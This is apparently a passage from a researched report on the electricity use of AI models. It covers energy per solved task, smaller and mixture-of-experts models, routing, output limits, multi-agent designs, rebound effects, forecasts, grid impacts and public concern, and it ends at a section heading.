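Energy per solved task is the total energy used on a set of tasks, including failed attempts, divided by the number of tasks completed correctly. Suppose a small model uses 1 Wh per attempt and succeeds one time in ten, while a large model uses 5 Wh and succeeds four times in five. The small model needs ten attempts on average for each success, which takes 10 Wh. The large model needs 1.25 attempts, or 6.25 Wh. The small model therefore uses a fifth as much energy per attempt but 60 per cent more per solved task.

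If a share p of attempts succeeds, the general formula is:

energy per solved task = energy of a successful attempt + (1 − p) ÷ p × energy of a failed attempt

Li, Gunawardena and Li (2026), in *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation*, measured this for AI agents at the University of Alberta. The agents ran on a small Nvidia machine and worked on simulated power converters, the circuits that change one form of electricity into another. In one kind of task the agent had to find and repair a fault, and a separate script checked the result. Two open models compare as follows, counting only the chip's energy:

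| Model | Successful repairs | Average energy per attempt | Energy per successful repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 8 of 111 | 15.5 kJ (4.3 Wh) | 215 kJ (60 Wh) |
| Flash-Next | 141 of 193 | 70 kJ (19 Wh) | 96 kJ (27 Wh) |

Flash-Next used 4.5 times as much energy per attempt as the other model, but less than half as much per repair. The two models may not have faced the same mix of faults. This could affect the comparison, because Flash-Next used four times as much energy per repair on the largest converter models as on the smallest.

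The measure assumes that somebody notices each failure and tries again. A script can do that for a circuit or a piece of code, but few chat answers come with a test, and the formula leaves out the consequences of acting on a wrong one. It also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. A small model may solve some tasks every time and others never, and retrying won't help with those it never solves.

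### Smaller models and distillation

Distillation is a common way to make a small model better than its size would suggest. Developers have a large model, the teacher, answer many questions, and then train a smaller one, the student, to reproduce the answers or the probabilities that the teacher gave to each possible next token. Google makes its Gemini Flash and Flash-Lite models this way. With a smaller model, the chip has fewer parameters to fetch for every token, and, as Elsworth and colleagues point out, a service can run larger batches without slowing its replies.

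There is little direct evidence on what distillation saves and loses. Elsworth and colleagues give no separate figure for it, and the trade-off tables in the review by Masthan Ali and colleagues include no result for distillation alone.

Comparing a small and a large model from one family is a rough substitute. *Towards Green AI* reports such a comparison on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems with tests. Each model ran on a single chip, one request at a time, first with a plain prompt and then with an instruction to reason step by step:

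| Model and prompt | Tokens written | Problems solved | Energy per attempt (J) | Energy per solved problem (J) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, plain | 107 | 69% | 575 | 830 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B, plain | 260 | 63% | 1,021 | 1,620 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, step by step | 107 | 74% | 576 | 780 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B, step by step | 82 | 69% | 334 | 480 |

The 3-billion-parameter model used about a quarter less energy per token than the larger model. With the plain prompt, it still used twice as much energy per solved problem because it wrote more than twice as much text. With the step-by-step prompt, it wrote less than the larger model and used about 40 per cent less energy per solved problem, but was five percentage points less accurate. A smaller model therefore saves energy only if its answers are short enough, which here depended on the prompt.

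### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model divides many of its parameters into groups called experts, and a small component selects a few experts for each token. The chip does not read or calculate with the other experts, so the number of active parameters is much smaller than the total.

Chung and colleagues compared models from Alibaba's Qwen 3 family on hard science questions. A dense model with 32 billion parameters used 3.56 times as much energy per token as a version with 30 billion, of which 3 billion were active. The saving is much smaller than the tenfold difference in active parameters. All 30 billion still have to be stored in the chip's memory, taking up space that could otherwise hold more requests.

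Memory matters even more for very large models. The Qwen 3 version with 235 billion parameters uses only 22 billion of them at a time, fewer than the dense 32-billion model, yet it used more energy per token because its parameters had to be spread over several chips. A dense model of that size would use far more. Elsworth and colleagues credit mixture-of-experts designs with cutting calculations and data transfer by 10 to 100 times, but the Qwen results suggest that the energy saving is much smaller.

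Chung and colleagues did not compare the quality of the answers, and two models with similar totals may not be equally good. The benchmark by Niu and colleagues comes closer to a fair comparison. Masthan Ali and colleagues report that in this benchmark Mixtral 8x7B, a mixture-of-experts model, used about as much energy per token as a dense model with 8 billion parameters, but its quality was closer to that of a much larger one. It used two to three times less energy than dense models of similar accuracy, which is probably the better estimate of what the design saves without a loss of quality.

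### Google's 33-fold fall

Google reported that the energy used by its median Gemini prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025, the largest saving any AI company has published from its own measurements. Elsworth and colleagues attribute a factor of 23 to better models and 1.4 to busier machines, which together account for nearly all of the fall. The median prompt used 0.24 Wh in May 2025, which implies about 8 Wh a year earlier.

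Because Google's median depends on which model serves the middle prompt, a shift in traffic alone could produce a fall of this size. Suppose an assistant runs two models that never change (the numbers are invented):

| | Prompts to a light model (0.24 Wh) | Prompts to a heavy model (8 Wh) | Median (Wh) | Mean (Wh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 40% | 60% | 8 | 4.9 |
| Second year | 60% | 40% | 0.24 | 3.3 |

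The median falls 33-fold, while the mean falls by a third. Moving a fifth of the prompts is enough to produce the whole result.

Some of that shift would be a real energy saving. If Google now sends Flash the questions that a larger model used to answer, each one takes less energy. If the service instead gained many new users who ask a light model simple questions, the median falls even though existing questions take no less energy than before. The published figures do not separate the two cases.

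Some of the 33-fold fall almost certainly comes from using different models. Oviedo and colleagues' estimates imply a three- to fivefold saving for a model that stays the same, which would leave a factor of roughly 7 to 11 for smaller models, new designs and changes in the mix. This calculation is rough because Google's software at the start of 2024 may have been less efficient than their estimates assume. Google also reports that manufacturing emissions per median prompt fell 36-fold because each prompt took up fewer machine-hours. That suggests the median prompt now takes much less computing, but the figure is ambiguous in the same way as the 33-fold fall, because both describe only the model that handles the median prompt.

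To settle the question, Google would have to publish the mean energy per prompt for both months and test the two median models on the same questions. Without that test, nobody outside the company can tell whether answers got better or worse as the energy fell.

### Sending easy questions to small models

Routing means choosing a model for each request. One kind of router judges the difficulty of a question before any model answers it. Another, called a cascade, lets a small model answer first and passes the question to a larger one if the small model's confidence is low. The energy for a cascade is:

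energy per question = energy of the small model + share passed on × energy of the large model

If the small model uses 0.1 Wh per question, the large one uses 1 Wh and the cascade passes 30 per cent of questions to the large model, the average is 0.4 Wh, which is 60 per cent less than using the large model for every question. The cascade saves energy as long as it passes on fewer than 90 per cent of questions. The risk to quality lies in the 70 per cent it doesn't pass on, because the small model will have answered some of those confidently but wrongly.

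Masthan Ali and colleagues collected encouraging results. One cascade used up to 19.8 times less energy than other serving systems, while its accuracy fell from 90.5 to 89.8 per cent. Another router cut energy use by 67.5 per cent and kept 93.6 per cent of the response quality. If the lost quality means 6.4 per cent fewer correct answers, energy per solved task still falls by about 65 per cent.

A third system saved 31 per cent and raised accuracy by 22 per cent. A router can beat a single model when different models are good at different things, but a gain that large probably reflects a weak baseline. The savings in these studies also depend heavily on the baseline. Routing saves a lot compared with a service that sends every question to its largest model, but a company that already offers a light model by default has less to gain.

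### Limits on reasoning and output

The most direct way to cut energy use is to make the model write less. This matters most for reasoning models, whose long chains of reasoning use several times as much energy as a direct answer. Developers can turn reasoning off, choose a lower effort setting, or limit the number of tokens.

A token limit works badly when it cuts off unfinished answers. *Towards Green AI* reports that the small reasoning model Qwen3-4B solved 40 per cent of the HumanEval problems with a limit of 300 tokens and 68 per cent with a limit of 1,000. The higher limit tripled the energy per attempt, so energy per solved problem rose despite the higher success rate.

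Much of the extra energy went into text that nobody needed. Qwen3-4B and two other models kept writing after they had finished the requested function, adding test cases, usage examples or blank lines until they reached the limit. The remedy was to have software check the code after every finished line and stop the model as soon as the code passed its tests. For Qwen3-4B the results were:

| Token limit | Stops when the tests pass | Problems solved | Energy per attempt (J) | Energy per solved problem (J) |
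|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | No | 40% | 1,508 | 3,770 |
| 1,000 | No | 68% | 4,616 | 6,790 |
| 300 | Yes | 38% | 840 | 2,210 |
| 1,000 | Yes | 71% | 1,116 | 1,570 |

The best combination was a high token limit with a good stopping rule. Across three models and two limits, early stopping cut energy use by 44 to 89 per cent in five of the six cases, with accuracy about unchanged. In the sixth, pausing to run tests used more energy than early stopping saved, and energy use rose by 6 per cent. The method needs tests written before the code, which most programming work outside benchmarks does not have.

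For agents, a tight token limit can be worse than no limit. In the harder Alberta tasks, the agent had to build a converter model from a written specification. With a limit of 115,000 output tokens, Flash-Next succeeded in 1 of 48 attempts. In 26 of the others, it handed in the empty starting template because it had run out of tokens before building anything. Including the failed attempts, Li and colleagues found that the one success took 8,357 kJ (2.3 kWh) and about 70 hours of running time.

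Doubling the budget to 230,000 tokens raised the success rate to 32 of 62, and a larger model on two machines succeeded in 9 of 10. Energy per solved task fell by a factor of 8 to 14, although a failed attempt could use twice as much energy as before. The agent did not need to be told about the larger budget, since it passed all four times when its instructions still gave the old limit but the software enforced the new one.

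The Alberta researchers also added a running count of used and remaining tokens to everything the agent read. Attempts that hit the token limit fell from 10 of 24 to 2 of 16, and energy per solved task fell by about 40 per cent. The success rate did not change significantly, so the saving came from more attempts ending before the limit.

Results for reasoning effort point in both directions:

- **Building a converter model.** Without reasoning, Flash-Next made five times as many tool calls, filled its context faster and used about five times as much energy per solved task.
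- **Tuning a controller.** With reasoning on, eight attempts took 4.4 hours of reasoning and produced three successes. With reasoning off, each success took about two minutes.
- **A higher effort setting.** One local model used five times as much energy per solved task and succeeded less often.
- **A stronger model.** OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which ran in the cloud, worked on six design tasks, with 12 attempts at a low setting and 12 at a high one. It succeeded in six attempts at each setting, but wrote 2.2 times as many tokens at the high one.

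These comparisons rest on few attempts, and none of the differences in success rate between effort settings was statistically significant, but they suggest that developers should test a low setting first. The same applies to answer length on simple questions. *Towards Green AI* compared one-letter answers about a code repository with explained ones. The explanations raised one model's score from 17 to 18 correct out of 50 and multiplied its energy use by nine.

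A more capable model can also use fewer tokens. On the same building tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded in all 12 attempts with the smaller budget and never used more than half of it. It used 29,000 output tokens per solved task, compared with 400,000 for Flash-Next with the larger budget. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much energy GPT-6.1 Sol uses per token, but it would have to be about 14 times as much as Flash-Next uses for the two models to use the same energy per solved task.

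### Shorter prompts

Prompt compression uses a small model to delete the words that seem to matter least before the main model reads the prompt. This can make a service cheaper, since providers charge for input tokens, but its effect on energy is less certain. In Ruf and Detyniecki's measurements, writing an output token took at least 150 times as much energy as reading an input token. At that lowest ratio, deleting 500 input tokens saves about as much energy as writing three or four output tokens uses, so even a slightly longer answer can cancel the saving.

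Johnson (2026), in *The Compression Paradox in LLM Inference*, tested this on two commercial models with programming, mathematics and general-knowledge questions:

| Share of the prompt kept | Answers that passed, both models | Energy, DeepSeek-Chat | Energy, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 26.0% | – | – |
| 70% | 1.5% | +257% | +2.4% |
| 50% | 0.1% | +753% | −26% |
| 30% | 0.2% | +2,140% | +22% |

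After compression removed most of the prompt, DeepSeek-Chat's answers grew from an average of 21 tokens to 798, while GPT-4o-mini's stayed between 20 and 39. The compression raised energy use more than 20-fold with DeepSeek-Chat and changed it modestly with GPT-4o-mini. Even the apparent 26 per cent saving was worthless, because hardly any of the answers were right.

Several details weaken the experiment. Johnson calculated energy from token counts and assumed that an output token takes only four times as much as an input token, far below the measured ratios. The result for GPT-4o-mini was 0.0066 joules per answer, which is less than a chip uses to write a single token in any of the measurements by Chung and colleagues. Only the relative changes are therefore meaningful. The models passed just 26 per cent of the tests even with the full prompt, and 21 tokens is too short for many programming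 answers, so the set-up may have held them back. Johnson's earlier work had found that answers to code questions kept their quality with 40 per cent of the prompt removed.

The finding that answers can get longer when a prompt loses information is still plausible, and it is easy to check. Developers who compress prompts should measure the length and correctness of the answers as well as the length of the input.

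Carefully rewriting prompts seems safer than automatically deleting parts of them. Masthan Ali and colleagues cite a study in which prompts rewritten to save energy reduced energy use by 20 to 45 per cent with no loss of accuracy. In another study, asking for output in a compact format reduced the number of tokens by 15 to 49 per cent, but accuracy fell.

### One agent or several

Some developers divide a task among several agents with different roles, such as a programmer and a reviewer. Each agent reads the work of the others and adds its own text, so the number of tokens grows quickly.

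In *Engineering Sustainable Agents*, published in October 2026, Astekin, Tun and colleagues compared a single model call with designs that used one, two and four agents. They tested each design on five kinds of software work, including writing code, finding security flaws and reading system logs. The experiment used six open models, two prompt styles and three machines, for a total of 1,840 runs.

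The four-agent design used 6.36 times as much energy as the single call on average and took 6.07 times as long. The single call also had the highest average accuracy on four of the five tasks. Four agents did best only at finding security flaws, where one looked for weaknesses, another defended the code, a third summarised the argument and a fourth decided.

Astekin and colleagues then looked for set-ups that no other set-up beat on accuracy, energy and speed together. Of the 66 they found, 36 were single calls, 23 used one agent, 6 used two agents and 1 used four.

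If four agents use 6.36 times as much energy on average as a single call, they must succeed 6.36 times as often to match it on energy per solved task. That is impossible once the single call succeeds more than about 16 per cent of the time. Several agents can therefore save energy only on tasks that a single call nearly always fails, though they may still be worth using where failure is so serious that the extra electricity hardly matters.

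The experiment covered short tasks and small models, most with 4 to 7 billion parameters, so it does not show how teams of the strongest models perform on projects that take hours. Astekin and colleagues themselves cite a four-agent system that resolved up to eight times as many real software issues as GPT-4 did alone.

The information the extra calls add probably matters more than their number. When writing code, the four agents analysed the request, wrote the program, reviewed it and judged it, but none of them ran it, although a failed test provides more new information than another model's opinion of the program. In Alberta, by contrast, the largest gain came from returning a simulation result after each attempt at tuning a controller. Success on one task rose from 3 of 160 to 15 of 16.

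### Where researchers have measured the trade-off

The review by Masthan Ali and colleagues, published in November 2026, shows which savings come with evidence about quality. They sorted the 123 studies by the part of the system that each one changed. For 63 of them, which changed only one part, they counted how many measured energy, accuracy and speed together:

| What the study changed | Studies | Measured all three |
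|---|---|---|
| Input and output, such as prompts and stopping rules | 6 | 3 |
| The model, such as its design or precision | 15 | 11 |
| Serving, such as batching and routing | 26 | 19 |
| Hardware | 16 | 5 |

The review has no equivalent count for the other 60 studies, which combined several measures. Trade-offs are best covered for routing, other serving methods and quantisation. The low count for hardware matters less, because a different chip or clock speed rarely changes what a model writes. Evidence is thinnest for prompts and output limits, where the risk to quality is high and the possible savings are large.

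Masthan Ali and colleagues conclude that energy use is more closely related to speed than to accuracy, and that methods that remove only redundant work usually preserve accuracy. This conclusion may be too favourable because they left out studies that only compared existing systems, so many of the remaining results probably come from researchers testing their own methods.

The tests are also narrow. Twenty-nine studies used question-answering and reasoning benchmarks, while 11 used code generation, six used long contexts and two used images or video. A method that does not lower scores on short questions may still do worse in a long coding session, where one early mistake can spoil the later work. Of the 123 studies, 63 do not name the tool they used to measure energy, and only six used a separate power meter.

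Most of the studies report energy in total, per token or per request. For agents and other multi-step work, Masthan Ali and colleagues suggest reporting energy per completed task or successful answer. A study that already records energy and accuracy could publish that figure with almost no extra work by dividing energy by accuracy.

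## Whether efficiency lowers total electricity use

The savings described so far are per token, per answer or per solved task. The total electricity that power plants must supply also depends on how much people use AI. Cheaper answers encourage more use, so the total can fall by a smaller percentage than the electricity used per answer, or even rise.

### The rebound effect

The rebound effect is the part of an efficiency saving that is lost because cheaper use leads to more use. Santetti (2025), in *The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles*, gives the standard formula:

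rebound effect = (1 − actual saving ÷ expected saving) × 100 per cent

Suppose a service uses 100 MWh a day and its engineers halve the energy per answer, for an expected saving of 50 MWh. If a lower price leads people to ask 20 per cent more questions, the service uses 60 MWh and saves only 40 MWh. The extra questions use 10 MWh of the expected 50 MWh saving, so the rebound effect is 20 per cent. If people ask twice as many questions, the saving disappears and the rebound effect is 100 per cent.

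When the rebound exceeds 100 per cent, greater efficiency raises total energy use. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient coal engines had increased coal consumption. It occurs only if the lower price increases demand by a larger factor than the energy per use falls. If demand grows less than that, the rebound is partial and total energy use still falls.

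The rebound effect includes only the extra use that efficiency gains cause. People also use AI more because the models have improved, so a rise in total electricity use does not by itself demonstrate the Jevons paradox.

The size of the rebound depends on how much a saving lowers the price, and electricity is a small part of what AI costs. The IEA puts the capital cost of an advanced AI data centre at $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, or $8,000 to $10,000 a year over five years. The electricity to run one kilowatt all year costs about $900 at 10 cents per kWh. Better cooling that cut the electricity bill by a tenth would lower the total cost by only about 1 per cent, which gives people little reason to use more AI. Software that doubles the tokens per chip roughly halves the total cost per token, so it should cause a much larger rebound.

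Economists have mostly studied rebound across whole economies, where it includes indirect effects, such as people spending the money they save on other goods that take energy to make. Santetti's review includes simulations in which rebound is 30 to 50 per cent for Britain and 87 per cent for Spain. Statistical studies of the United States, including his own, tend to find a rebound close to 100 per cent within three or four years, though one estimate is only 13 per cent. None of these figures is specific to AI, and they vary too widely to show whether AI's rebound is partial.

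### The argument that efficiency is not enough

Wiesner, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI*, argue that efficiency gains will not contain AI's electricity use. Their argument has five steps:

1. Efficiency kept data-centre electricity stable in the past partly because demand for each new service eventually levelled off. Between 2010 and 2018, computation grew by 550 per cent and electricity use by only about 6 per cent.
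2. Hardware and buildings are approaching physical limits, so large gains of that kind are no longer realistic.
3. Software can still improve, but each gain makes models cheaper to run, and companies respond by running them more.
4. Demand for reasoning has no saturation point, because a model can turn extra computing into longer reasoning, better answers and new training data.
5. Companies will therefore spend any gains on deeper reasoning and larger deployments, even if hardware becomes 10 times more efficient and software 1,000 times.

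Wiesner and colleagues draw on a 2025 paper about the Jevons paradox in AI by Sasha Luccioni, Emma Strubell and Kate Crawford. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) cites Luccioni and her co-authors for a similar warning that demand for computing could outgrow efficiency gains. It also reports that Google's emissions were 51 per cent higher in 2024 than in 2019, despite the company's efficiency improvements.

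An efficient data centre building has little left to save. One with a PUE of 1.1 could cut its electricity use by at most 9 per cent by eliminating all its overhead. Chips may have more room to improve. According to the IEA, the performance per watt of leading AI processors rose by 30 to 40 per cent a year over the past decade, although progress is slowing.

The fourth step matters most, and demand for chat appears to have a limit. The IEA calculates that the electricity data centres use today could generate more text than all the world's adults could read in a year. Reading time limits agents less, because they can work for hours without anyone reading along. But somebody has to pay for that work, and extra reasoning brings diminishing returns. In the Alberta tests, GPT-6.1 Sol wrote 2.2 times as many tokens at its high effort setting and solved no more tasks. Demand for reasoning probably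 has a limit too, but it could be far above current use, which would support Wiesner and colleagues' conclusion for many years.

Oviedo and colleagues reply that past forecasts of runaway growth proved wrong because they ignored efficiency. A 1999 forecast had the internet using half of America's electricity by 2010, but data centres peaked at around 2 per cent. A 2015 projection put data centres at 8,000 TWh a year by 2030 (a terawatt-hour, or TWh, is 1,000 gigawatt-hours). Oviedo and colleagues give an updated range of 600 to 800 TWh. Current forecasts are higher, at 950 TWh or more, but still far below 8,000.

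For the next few years, a shortage of chips and power may matter more than either argument. When a company has more work than its chips can handle, an efficiency gain lets the same chips answer more requests while drawing about as much power, so the rebound is close to 100 per cent. Total electricity use then depends mainly on how many chips companies can buy and connect. The IEA forecasts electricity use from server shipments rather than the number of queries.

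Wiesner and colleagues propose caps on the energy available to data centres, or taxes that make users pay for environmental damage. A cap prevents rebound by definition, though a national cap could move construction abroad. A tax works by offsetting the fall in price that efficiency brings. At the costs above, a tax that doubled the price of electricity would raise the cost of AI by only about a tenth, so a tax would need to be very high to limit use.

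### How much growth a 33-fold saving can absorb

Google's reported 33-fold fall in the energy of its median prompt gives a sense of scale. If all prompts had become 33 times more efficient and the saving had caused all the growth in use, the results would be:

| Growth in use | Total electricity, compared with before | Rebound effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 0% |
| 3-fold | 9% | 6% |
| 17-fold | 52% | 50% |
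| 33-fold | 100% | 100% |
| 66-fold | 200% | 203% |

After a 33-fold efficiency gain, people would have to run more than 33 times as many tasks of the same kind for total electricity use to rise. The number of tasks would need to grow much less if people moved to heavier ones. In TokWatt's reference values, a coding-agent task uses 440 times as much energy as a short chat answer. Even if both became 33 times more efficient, one agent task would use as much energy as about 13 chat answers did before.

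If the number of requests stayed the same, agent tasks would cancel the whole 33-fold saving once they replaced about 7 per cent of chat requests. This result depends heavily on TokWatt's figure of 150 Wh per task. Estimates for one engineer's work ranged from 13 to 330 Wh per task, depending on the method. The threshold would be 3 per cent at 330 Wh and 86 per cent at 13 Wh.

Figures for 2025 suggest that AI use became heavier. The IEA reports that energy per AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, while electricity use by AI-focused data centres grew by half. Together, these figures imply that the data centres did about 15 times as much work, measured in tasks of the kind run a year earlier. Major model providers reported only three times as many active users, so most of the growth probably came from more or heavier tasks per user. The calculation is rough because these data centres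 also train models.

### Microsoft's scenario for a billion queries a day

Oviedo and colleagues estimated the electricity needed to answer 1 billion queries a day, including an allowance for spare machines and uneven demand. In one version all the queries are standard. In another, 10 per cent are long queries, with a median of 5,000 output tokens. They then assumed efficiency gains of 1.5 to 3 times:

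| Queries | Current efficiency (GWh a day) | After efficiency gains (GWh a day) |
|---|---|---|
| All standard | 0.73 | 0.33 |
| 10% long | 1.7 | 0.8 |

Based on these figures, a long query uses about 10 Wh on average, 14 times as much as a standard one. The efficiency gains offset nearly all of the extra electricity used by long queries, so the total ends up only slightly higher than it started. If 20 per cent of queries were long, the total would be about 1.3 GWh even with the same gains, over 70 per cent higher than it started.

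The scenario cannot show whether efficiency lowers total electricity use, because it fixes the number of queries at 1 billion and so excludes rebound, the extra use that efficiency can cause. Oviedo and colleagues acknowledge that lower costs can lead to more queries, longer answers and more agent work. They conclude that efficiency can moderate growth in demand, but this is reasonable only if the savings do not greatly increase use.

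### What a billion users would need

Bahi offers a simple rule for turning personal use into demand on the grid. If N people each use E watt-hours a day:

average power = N × E ÷ 24 hours

For a billion people, 24 Wh each per day equals one gigawatt (a billion watts), about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Bahi applied the rule to several patterns of use, three of which are:

| Daily use per person | Wh per person | Average power for a billion people (GW) | TWh per year |
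|---|---|---|---|
| 20 short answers, 3 reasoning answers | 21 | 0.88 | 7.7 |
| The same, plus 1 long document, 1 agent task and 2 images | 176 | 7.3 | 64 |
| 20 short answers, 10 agent tasks | 1,510 | 63 | 550 |

The last pattern would use nearly as much electricity as all the world's data centres in 2026. Bahi presents these patterns as illustrations, not forecasts, and they exclude future efficiency gains.

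A billion users is realistic, since ChatGPT had about that many each week in June 2026, according to Ostrovsky. Most people use free chatbots, though, so ten agent tasks a day for each user is not realistic yet. The energy per agent task matters as much here as it did for the 33-fold saving. The last pattern would need about 6 GW at 13 Wh per task and 138 GW at 330 Wh.

### Current totals and forecasts

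Electricity demand from data centres grew by 17 per cent in 2025, compared with 3 per cent for electricity demand overall, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. The IEA's forecast for 2030 is lower than the one from Gartner (2026), a business research company:

| TWh per year | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEA, all data centres | 485 | – | – | 950 |
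| IEA, AI-focused data centres | 155 | – | – | 465 |
| Gartner, all data centres | 447 | 565 | 702 | over 1,200 |
| Gartner, AI servers without cooling | 95 | 175 | 258 | – |

Gartner and the IEA give fairly similar estimates of AI's electricity use in 2025. Gartner lists cooling and other infrastructure separately, at 159 TWh. Adding a proportional share of that to its figure for AI servers gives about 147 TWh, a third of all data-centre electricity. The IEA's estimate is 155 TWh. AI therefore used about 0.5 per cent of the world's electricity that year.

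Forecasts for 2030 are less certain. Gartner raised its estimate by more than a fifth in seven months, from the 980 TWh it expected in November 2025 (Gartner, 2025). The IEA kept its forecast almost unchanged despite the surge in investment, because it expects shortages of memory chips, transformers and grid connections to slow construction.

Bahi cites a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory report estimating that US data centres used 176 TWh in 2023, or 4.4 per cent of national electricity consumption. The report projected that they would use 325 to 580 TWh by 2028, or 6.7 to 12 per cent.

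The IEA also modelled a High Efficiency case, in which people want as much AI as in its main forecast but companies use smaller models and more efficient methods. In *How much electricity does AI consume?*, Hannah Ritchie writes that the highest and lowest of the IEA's four cases for 2030 are within about 100 TWh of the main one. Extra efficiency would therefore cut data-centre electricity use in 2030 by at most about a tenth compared with the main forecast, and use would still nearly double by then. The main forecast already includes large efficiency gains.

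### How much of AI's electricity goes to chatbots

Ritchie, who writes about energy and environmental data, also reports a rough IEA calculation of the electricity needed to answer the world's text queries. It assumes 10 billion queries a day, about the number of Google searches, at a generous 1 Wh each. That comes to 3.65 TWh a year, or about 2 per cent of the 155 TWh used by AI-focused data centres.

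Based on Microsoft's scenario, ChatGPT would use about 1.6 TWh a year, or 1 per cent of the total, at 2.5 billion queries a day, a tenth of them long. Even if the estimate of energy per query were far off, chat would still be a small part of AI's electricity use.

Nobody outside the companies knows how the other 98 per cent is divided. Ritchie suggests it includes AI summaries in search results, social media recommendations, advertising, translation, business software and video generation. Final training runs explain little of it. Training xAI's large model Grok 4 reportedly used 0.31 TWh, a figure Ritchie cites. But developers use far more computing on experiments than on final runs, so experiments may account for a large part of the 98 per cent.

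Language models' total share is therefore unknown, but it is certainly larger than 2 per cent, because training, search summaries and coding agents also use electricity. The largest companies could settle the question by publishing their electricity use by type of work.

### Effects outside data centres

AI may also change how much energy offices, factories and lorries use. He, Wang and colleagues (*AI adoption induces divergent net energy changes across economic sectors*, 2026) estimated this change for the United States from the tasks AI could do in each occupation and the energy each sector uses. Full adoption of AI would save 64 TWh a year in commercial buildings but add 366 TWh in industry and 328 TWh in transport. The net increase of about 630 TWh, which includes gas and oil, is more than three times what American data centres used in 2023.

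The increases come from the assumption that cheaper production leads to much more output. If AI reduces the energy per unit of output by a share η, total energy rises once output grows by more than η ÷ (1 − η). The midpoints of He and colleagues' ranges for industry imply a 17 per cent saving per unit, which 20 per cent more output would cancel, and output growth of 58 per cent.

That growth rate is doubtful. No AI-specific rebound estimates exist for these sectors, so He and colleagues used figures from research on other technologies. Many of those figures describe the share of a saving that is lost, but the main calculation treats them as growth in output, a much larger effect. A more cautious conversion in the same paper halves the net increase, to about 320 TWh. Their work shows that effects outside data centres could be larger than the electricity AI uses directly, but neither the size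 nor the direction of those effects is well established.

The IEA estimates that known uses of AI could save 3 per cent of the world's final energy consumption by 2035 if companies adopt them widely, but that faster economic growth from AI could raise energy demand by 1 to 4 per cent.

### Grids and electricity bills

Data centres can strain a local grid even though they use a small share of the world's electricity. According to Ritchie, they account for more than 20 per cent of electricity use in Ireland and more than a quarter in Virginia. The IEA looked at 21 large AI data centres that companies are building in the United States and found that all but two lie no more than 65 kilometres from a city of at least 100,000 people.

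An AI data centre may also repeatedly raise or lower its power demand by more than half its rated capacity within a second, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Operators are installing batteries to smooth these swings.

Grid companies also have to plan for data centres that may never open. In Texas, requests to connect large users, mostly data centres, grew from 63 GW in December 2024 to over 230 GW in January 2026. The state's highest demand on record was 85 GW. Developers will not build all of these projects, but utilities risk shortages if they plan for too few, and leave customers paying for unused equipment if they plan for too many.

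New demand can raise or lower bills because much of the cost of a grid is fixed. Suppose a grid costs $1 billion a year to run and sells 10 TWh, so customers pay 10 cents per kWh. A data centre that buys another 2 TWh without requiring new equipment lowers the price to 8.3 cents. If it requires new lines and power plants costing $400 million a year, and all customers share that cost, the price rises to 11.7 cents.

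The evidence up to 2025 mostly shows no general increase in electricity prices from growing demand. Ostrovsky cites a Berkeley Lab study in which American states with growing electricity demand tended to have lower average retail prices. Prices in Virginia, Oregon and Iowa, which have many data centres, often rose by less than the national average between 2020 and 2025. The IEA found no consistent link between demand growth and real retail prices across American states, Europe and Asia from 2019 to 2024. However, companies prefer to build where power is cheap and plentiful, so low prices may have attracted the data centres. Most of this period also came before the fastest growth in AI.

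Wholesale electricity prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states were 76 per cent higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. An independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of that increase to data centres. Some industry observers instead blame the grid operator's forecasts, pointing out that prices rose much less in Texas, where data centres are also expanding but forecasts matter less to pricing. Retail prices will rise by a smaller percentage because wholesale power is only part of a household's bill.

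Regulators can protect other customers by charging data centres for the equipment built to serve them. They can also offer faster connections to operators that agree to cut their use when the grid is short of power. For grids and bills, the timing of a saving can matter more than its size. Ostrovsky reports that cutting data centres' annual electricity use by 0.25 per cent, all at times of peak demand, could free 76 GW of capacity on the American grid. A cut of that size is equivalent to switching the data centres off for 22 hours a year.

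## Whether one person's use matters

Answering all the world's chatbot questions takes perhaps 2 per cent of the electricity that AI-focused data centres use. Many people still worry about the environmental impact of their own questions. According to Masley's *A short summary of my argument that using ChatGPT isn't bad*, some large organisations have refused to buy chatbot access for this reason.

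### What people say worries them

In July 2026 the polling centre AP-NORC and an energy institute at the University of Chicago surveyed 3,424 American adults and found that 53 per cent were very or extremely concerned about AI's environmental effects, up from 41 per cent in 2025 (Labow 2026, *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental consequences of AI*). Among people aged 18 to 29 the share rose from 38 to 60 per cent. Democrats accounted for much of the increase (Ramakrishnan and Sanders 2026, *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental impact of AI*). *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy 2026) reports a similar shift between January and September, though many people were unsure or knew little about data centres.

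This concern is mostly about the industry. Most people in the July survey were at least somewhat worried about local electricity prices, water supplies and power cuts, and most wanted data centres to pay for grid upgrades. About four in ten said individuals have a lot of responsibility for addressing climate change, while two in three said the same of large businesses.

Patkar, Rani and colleagues (2026), in *From Perception to Action*, asked 77 chatbot users about their habits in spring 2025. Most were academics, developers or students. About 69 per cent wanted an energy-efficient mode, but only 39 per cent would choose one that performed worse, and 30 per cent supported limits on use.

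Patkar and colleagues also report that 88 per cent of respondents misjudged how much energy chatbots use, but this finding is doubtful. The same percentage thought a ChatGPT question took two, five or ten times as much energy as a Google search, and by the researchers' own figures the right answer was between 7.5 and 10 times. Another question asked how many prompts use as much energy as one phone charge. The right answer, 30 to 40, does not seem to have been an option, and nearly half the respondents picked one of the two nearest, 20 and 50.

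### Whether seeing energy figures changes behaviour

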